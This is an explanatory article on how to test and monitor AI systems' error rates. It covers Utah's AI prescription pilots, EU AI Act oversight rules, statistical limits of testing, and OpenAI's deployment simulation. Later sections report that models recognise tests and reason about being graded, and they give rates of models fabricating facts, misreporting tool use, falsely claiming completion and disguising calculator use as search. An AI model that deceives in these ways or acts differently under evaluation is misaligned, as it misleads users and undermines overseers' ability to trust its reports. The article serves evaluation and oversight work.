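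Sources differ on the review schedule. 890 KDXU reports daily reviews in the middle stage and weekly samples afterwards, while the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and HealthDay report weekly reviews followed by monthly samples. The state also requires two physicians to approve each prescription in the first stage.

To advance, the AI must reach a set number of patients, physicians must agree with at least 95% of its decisions, and it must not have missed a single "hard stop", such as a pregnancy. The limit is stricter for more serious errors, much as it is in aviation.

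If every disagreement were an AI error, 95% agreement would mean an error rate (p) of 5%. Under the decision rule, skipping a $5 check that catches 80% of errors would then be worthwhile as long as an error did less than $125 of harm. An error involving a cream that irritates someone's skin probably falls below that limit, but one involving a drug that could put a patient in hospital doesn't.

In another Utah pilot, Legion Health's AI system renews prescriptions and must hand off any patient who shows signs of mania or suicidal thoughts. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, it needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Doctronic's early results, 91% agreement with one physician and 97% counting the second, would not have met either threshold.

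*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes Doctronic's pilot, which covers 192 drugs for conditions as different as diabetes and depression. At first, the whole pilot could move to the second stage after 250 prescriptions. The state later changed the agreement to require 250 for each group of medicines. This is sensible because errors may cluster in particular groups, so 250 correct renewals of blood pressure tablets would reveal little about how well the system handles antidepressants.

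Reviewing a 10% sample of prescriptions is better at catching repeated errors than isolated ones. A single bad prescription has a 90% chance of going unreviewed. If the system makes the same mistake ten times in a month, there is about a 65% chance that the sample includes at least one of the ten, and the reviewer must still notice the mistake. As further safeguards, the state returns every prescription to physician review after a severe adverse event and lets patients ask for a physician at any time.

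Staged withdrawal has its own weaknesses. A few hundred cases can't establish an error rate anywhere near 1 in 16,000, so the method suits only uses where errors do little harm. The evidence also applies only to the system that the physicians reviewed. Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes significant changes to an approved tool without the scrutiny it first received. And a company that has invested in a pilot may be tempted to lower its standards once results come in. For AI agents in finance, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum acceptable results before testing begins, and considering more test runs where mistakes have greater consequences. Utah similarly writes its benchmarks into a published agreement before a pilot starts.

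### What EU law will require

The European Union's AI Act has rules on accuracy and human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to maintain an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout their life. The provider must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how that was measured. The Act sets no maximum error rate, so the provider has to work out what is appropriate for the system's purpose, and a regulator may disagree.

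Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop it. Oversight should be proportionate to the risk, and the article doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. Its strictest rule covers systems that identify people at a distance from their faces or other physical traits. With some exceptions, nobody may act on such an identification until at least two people have separately confirmed it.

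These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 according to Cooley, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review. For AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028. An AI system that prescribed acne treatments in Europe would probably count as a medical device and get the later date, although existing medical device law would apply to it in the meantime. Most everyday questions to a chatbot fall outside the high-risk rules, so users will still decide whether to check those answers.

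## How much testing would show that a system is reliable enough?

Suppose a company needs an error rate below 1 in 16,000, the threshold for skipping a $5 check when a wrong answer does $100,000 of harm. It tests its system on 1,000 questions and finds no errors. This is weak evidence that the system meets the threshold, because a system that was wrong once in every 1,600 answers, ten times the threshold, would pass the same test more than half the time.

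### The rule of three

If each answer has the same independent probability p of being wrong, the chance of n right answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence looks for the error rate at which such a perfect run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

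p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, a test of n answers with no errors shows with 95% confidence that the system's true error rate is below 3/n. A system with a higher rate would make at least one error in such a test more than 95% of the time. To show a rate below 1 in 16,000, the system must therefore give about 3 × 16,000 = 48,000 answers without an error.

An error or two during the test doesn't make the claim impossible to support, but the test must then be much longer.

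| Errors found | 95% upper bound | Bound after 48,000 answers | Answers needed to show a rate below 1 in 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 1 in 16,000 | 48,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 1 in 10,100 | 76,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 1 in 7,600 | 101,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 1 in 4,600 | 168,000 |

Good systems often fail such a test. One with a true error rate of 1 in 32,000, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of giving 48,000 correct answers in a row. Bad systems can also pass if a company tests enough versions. A system exactly at the limit passes 5% of the time, so a company that tests ten such versions has a 40% chance that at least one will pass.

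Common benchmarks are far too small to support such a claim. The table shows the lowest upper bound on the error rate that each one could give, which a model would get only by making no errors.

| Test | Size | Lowest possible bound |
|---|---|---|
| Harvey LAB-AA | 120 tasks | 1 in 40 |
| First stage of Legion Health's pilot in Utah | 250 requests | 1 in 83 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 1,000 questions | 1 in 330 |
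| AA-Omniscience, version 1.1 | 3,000 questions | 1 in 1,000 |
| SimpleQA | 4,326 questions | 1 in 1,400 |
| Vectara's leaderboard | 7,700 articles | 1 in 2,600 |

Getting a model to answer 48,000 questions is fairly cheap, but grading the answers at $5 each would cost $240,000. If reviewers catch only 80% of errors, the company needs 60,000 answers with no errors found. An automatic judge costs less, but one that wrongly flags 1% of good answers would report about 480 errors in 48,000 answers even if there were none.

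### Why testing can't establish very low failure rates

Aviation engineers faced this problem before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. One copy would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

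The same arithmetic applies to language models, but running the tests can take less time. Flight-control software handles about ten inputs a second, so tests can't run much faster than real use. A company can put a month's worth of questions to a model in an afternoon. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 16 days. But they add that someone must also determine whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than running the program. Checking the answers is usually the main obstacle to testing language models.

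*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) similarly argues that, for software in general, faster computers had made very large simulated tests feasible, so the main doubts were about whether the test setup and the grading could be trusted.

Developers can't avoid long tests by fixing each error they find and extrapolating from the improvement, because the most frequent bugs show up first and the rare ones that remain take ever longer to find. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a real program's data. Removing six bugs had cut its failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. If the trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 bugs had been removed, but finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years.

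*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) warns that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to rule this out is to run the software for a long time afterwards. This argument is even stronger for language models, because further training to correct an error can change a model's answers on unrelated subjects, whereas a programmer who fixes a bug may change only a few lines.

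Combining several systems doesn't avoid the problem either. If three programs each fail once in a million runs and their failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli object that nobody can confirm independence without testing for joint failures, which takes as long as testing one extremely reliable system. They cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Language models also share many errors, so a company that uses one model to check another has to test the two together. The company would need about three million answers in which no error got past both models to show that this happens less than once in a million answers.

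Littlewood and Strigini also ask how much a perfect test should reassure someone who starts with no opinion about the system. On their assumptions, after t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another t hours is:

t₀/(t₀ + t)

The system therefore has only an even chance of running for the same length of time again without failing. The same formula works for answers instead of hours. After 48,000 right answers, there is a 50% chance that the next 48,000 are all right and a 95% chance that the next 2,500 are. A chatbot that answers 2,500 questions a day would then have a 95% chance of completing one more day without an error.

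Other evidence can justify more confidence, but a developer's record adds less than one might expect. If all n of a developer's earlier products met a standard, Littlewood and Strigini estimate a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next one will too. After eight models that all met the standard, that is 90%. Even this estimate assumes that the new model resembles the old ones, which is doubtful when its size, training and tools have all changed.

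One solution is not to rely on software for such low failure rates. Under British nuclear guidelines cited by Littlewood and Strigini, designers could not assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed a lower failure rate had to have separate safeguards. The fixed list of acne creams in Nolla's pilot is a safeguard of this kind.

### How many miles would prove driverless cars safe?

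*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same formula to driverless cars. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars did no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years.

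Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes much longer. If their true death rate were 20% lower, a company would need about 11 billion miles, or 500 years with the same fleet, for an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. But injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that the injury rate was no worse.

The calculation also works for comparing a model with doctors. Suppose doctors give a dangerous answer once in 1,000 questions. If the model's rate is 20% lower, showing this takes about 124,000 answers, but if it is 50% lower, about 12,400 are enough. Both figures assume that researchers already know the doctors' rate, and for most uses of language models they don't know the equivalent human rate.

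Driverless cars have since driven almost as far as RAND's simplest case required. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. By its count, they had 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance on similar roads. That is about three crashes instead of 58.

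The result is strong evidence, although Waymo did the analysis itself. Waymo could detect the difference because it was very large and because serious injuries are much more common than deaths. The result doesn't contradict Kalra and Paddock's argument that companies couldn't drive enough miles before release, because Waymo drove most of the miles after it had begun carrying passengers.

### What breaks the calculation

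The rule of three assumes that test questions are a random sample of the questions people will ask. Littlewood and Strigini stress that software's reliability depends on the environment in which it is used. Suppose that 1% of patients' questions are about medicines for children, and a chatbot gets 5% of these wrong. Those errors alone give an overall error rate of 1 in 2,000. If the test contains no questions about medicines for children, the chatbot could answer a million test questions without revealing the problem.

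Leaked questions cause a similar error, because a model that saw the answers in training may still fail on new questions. Benchmarks also become saturated, meaning the best models get nearly everything right. Developers then replace the easy questions with harder ones, which usually makes the test less like ordinary use.

Clustered errors reduce the evidence a test provides. A test might have 48,000 questions, made up of 100 versions each of 480 problems. If a model that can solve a problem gets every version right, the test contains 480 independent trials, and a perfect score shows only that the error rate is below about 1 in 160.

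The count of checked answers has to start again with each new model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues studied ChatGPT conversations with four successive OpenAI models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Their sample of GPT-5.1 conversations covers four weeks, and their GPT-5.2 sample begins two days later. A company that checked 1,000 answers a day would need 48 days to check 48,000, and by then it might already be using the next model.

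Changes in the prompts or tools can matter as much as a new model. Williams and colleagues tracked the weekly rate of each type of misbehaviour. For the typical type, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than it changed between one model and the next. They note that OpenAI updated its standing instructions and other settings during these periods, and the questions people asked may also have changed.

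Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It correctly identified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from ordinary tests, and mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests. The tests were often recognizable from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

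A model that can recognize a test when asked may not act on that recognition. In tests of scheming and cheating, GPT-5.2's reasoning referred to how it was being overseen or graded in 62% to 76% of cases, compared with 1.5% on a mathematics competition and 0.12% in real conversations. Recognizing a test therefore probably distorts results less in tests of factual knowledge than in tests of honesty. It can't give a model a fact it never learned, but it could make the model more careful about guessing.

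### Replaying real conversations before release

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation avoids some of these problems by testing on real conversations. Williams and colleagues take conversations from an earlier model, with identifying information removed, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model writes the next reply, and a judge model checks it for 20 types of misbehaviour. OpenAI uses the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release, then applies the same checks to real conversations with the new model to see whether the forecast was right.

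The simulated conversations look realistic to GPT-5.2, which classified 5.1% of them as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations. Across three releases, 13 rates of prohibited content, such as harassment, changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, while OpenAI's usual test, which consists of prompts that had caused trouble before, correctly predicted seven.

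The forecasts of actual rates were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared them with a baseline forecast that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 types, but was no better overall (p = 0.66). It was closer for 8 of the 11 types whose rates changed a lot, but a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on those, and nobody knows beforehand which types they will be.

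The table shows five types of dishonest behaviour, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Misreporting what tools did | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Falsely claiming to have finished | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

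The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misreport its tools about three times as often. It predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose by a fifth. Its worst forecast, for the calculator trick, was too low by a factor of 21.

Even the actual rate of fabricated facts, 322 in 100,000 or about 0.3%, includes only statements that the model's own reasoning indicated were untrue. If GPT-5.4 gave a wrong date and nothing in its reasoning indicated that the date was wrong, the error didn't count. The 0.3% is therefore not a hallucination rate, and a company can't use it to decide whether to check the model's facts.

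OpenAI registered its first predictions before it released GPT-5.4 and revised them after the release but before the researchers had looked at the results. The researchers later corrected two mistakes in the figures used for comparison, and both corrections made the simulation look worse. Publishing these details makes the study more credible, and other developers could usefully register forecasts of their error rates in the same way.

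Much of the error came from differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how tools behaved. The researchers estimate that without those differences, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. They say they have since fixed the suspected main cause. In a separate experiment on coding agents, they had another model imitate the tools and gave it access to the original code and records of past tool use. When a judge model tried to pick out the real transcript, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance.

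Outside researchers can use a weaker version of the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. They are accurate enough to distinguish a common problem from a rare one, but not to show that a rate is below a strict limit.

Replaying conversations still requires a large sample. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

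### Finding rare and dangerous errors

Random sampling wastes most checks on answers where a mistake would do little harm. Suppose 1% of the questions put to a medical chatbot are about doses. A random sample of 2,000 answers would include only about 20 about doses. The company running the chatbot could instead check 1,000 dose answers and 1,000 others, then weight the two error rates by how common each kind of answer is to estimate the overall rate.

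Suppose the company found errors in 1% of the dose answers, which make up 1% of all answers, and in 2% of the others. The overall error rate would be 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 2%, or about 2%. If a wrong dose does $50,000 of harm and any other error does $20, the expected harm per answer is $5.00 from dose errors and $0.40 from all other errors. The company should therefore work on the dose answers first, although they account for only about one error in 200.

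Targeted tests can also support much stronger claims than random ones. Suppose that one question in 1,000 involves a drug the patient is allergic to, and the chatbot handles 3,000 such test cases without an error. By the rule of three, its error rate on them is below 1 in 1,000, so such errors affect fewer than one in a million of all answers. A random sample would need three million answers to show this. But the test cases must resemble the real ones, and the company must know how common the real ones are. Targeted tests also can't reveal a danger that nobody thought to test for.

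### Monitoring after release

Some problems appear only in use, so a company has to keep checking a sample of answers after release. These checks quickly reveal large changes in the rate of common errors. If the error rate rises from 1% to 2%, a company that checks 1,000 answers a day will see about 20 errors a day instead of 10. Changes in the rate of rare errors are much harder to detect. If the rate doubles from 1 in 16,000 to 1 in 8,000, the same checks will find about four errors a month instead of two, a difference that could easily be chance.

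User reports can cover far more answers than any sample, but calculating an error rate from them requires a denominator, the total number of answers. Waymo's figures are informative because the company publishes its miles as well as its crashes. It points out that a growing fleet will have more crashes even if each mile becomes safer. The public list of court filings with invented material has no such denominator. A developer of legal software could provide one for its own product by publishing the number of documents the product generated along with the number of confirmed errors.

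Even when the total number of answers is known, user reports give only a minimum error rate. American regulators require Waymo to report its crashes, and its cars have sensors that detect them. Human drivers report fewer of theirs, and the regulators estimate that the police never hear about 32% of crashes that injure someone. Chatbot users probably report a much smaller share of errors, since many never discover that an answer was wrong. A company can estimate that share by checking a random sample of answers itself. If it estimates 500 serious errors a month and users report 25, they are reporting about one in 20.
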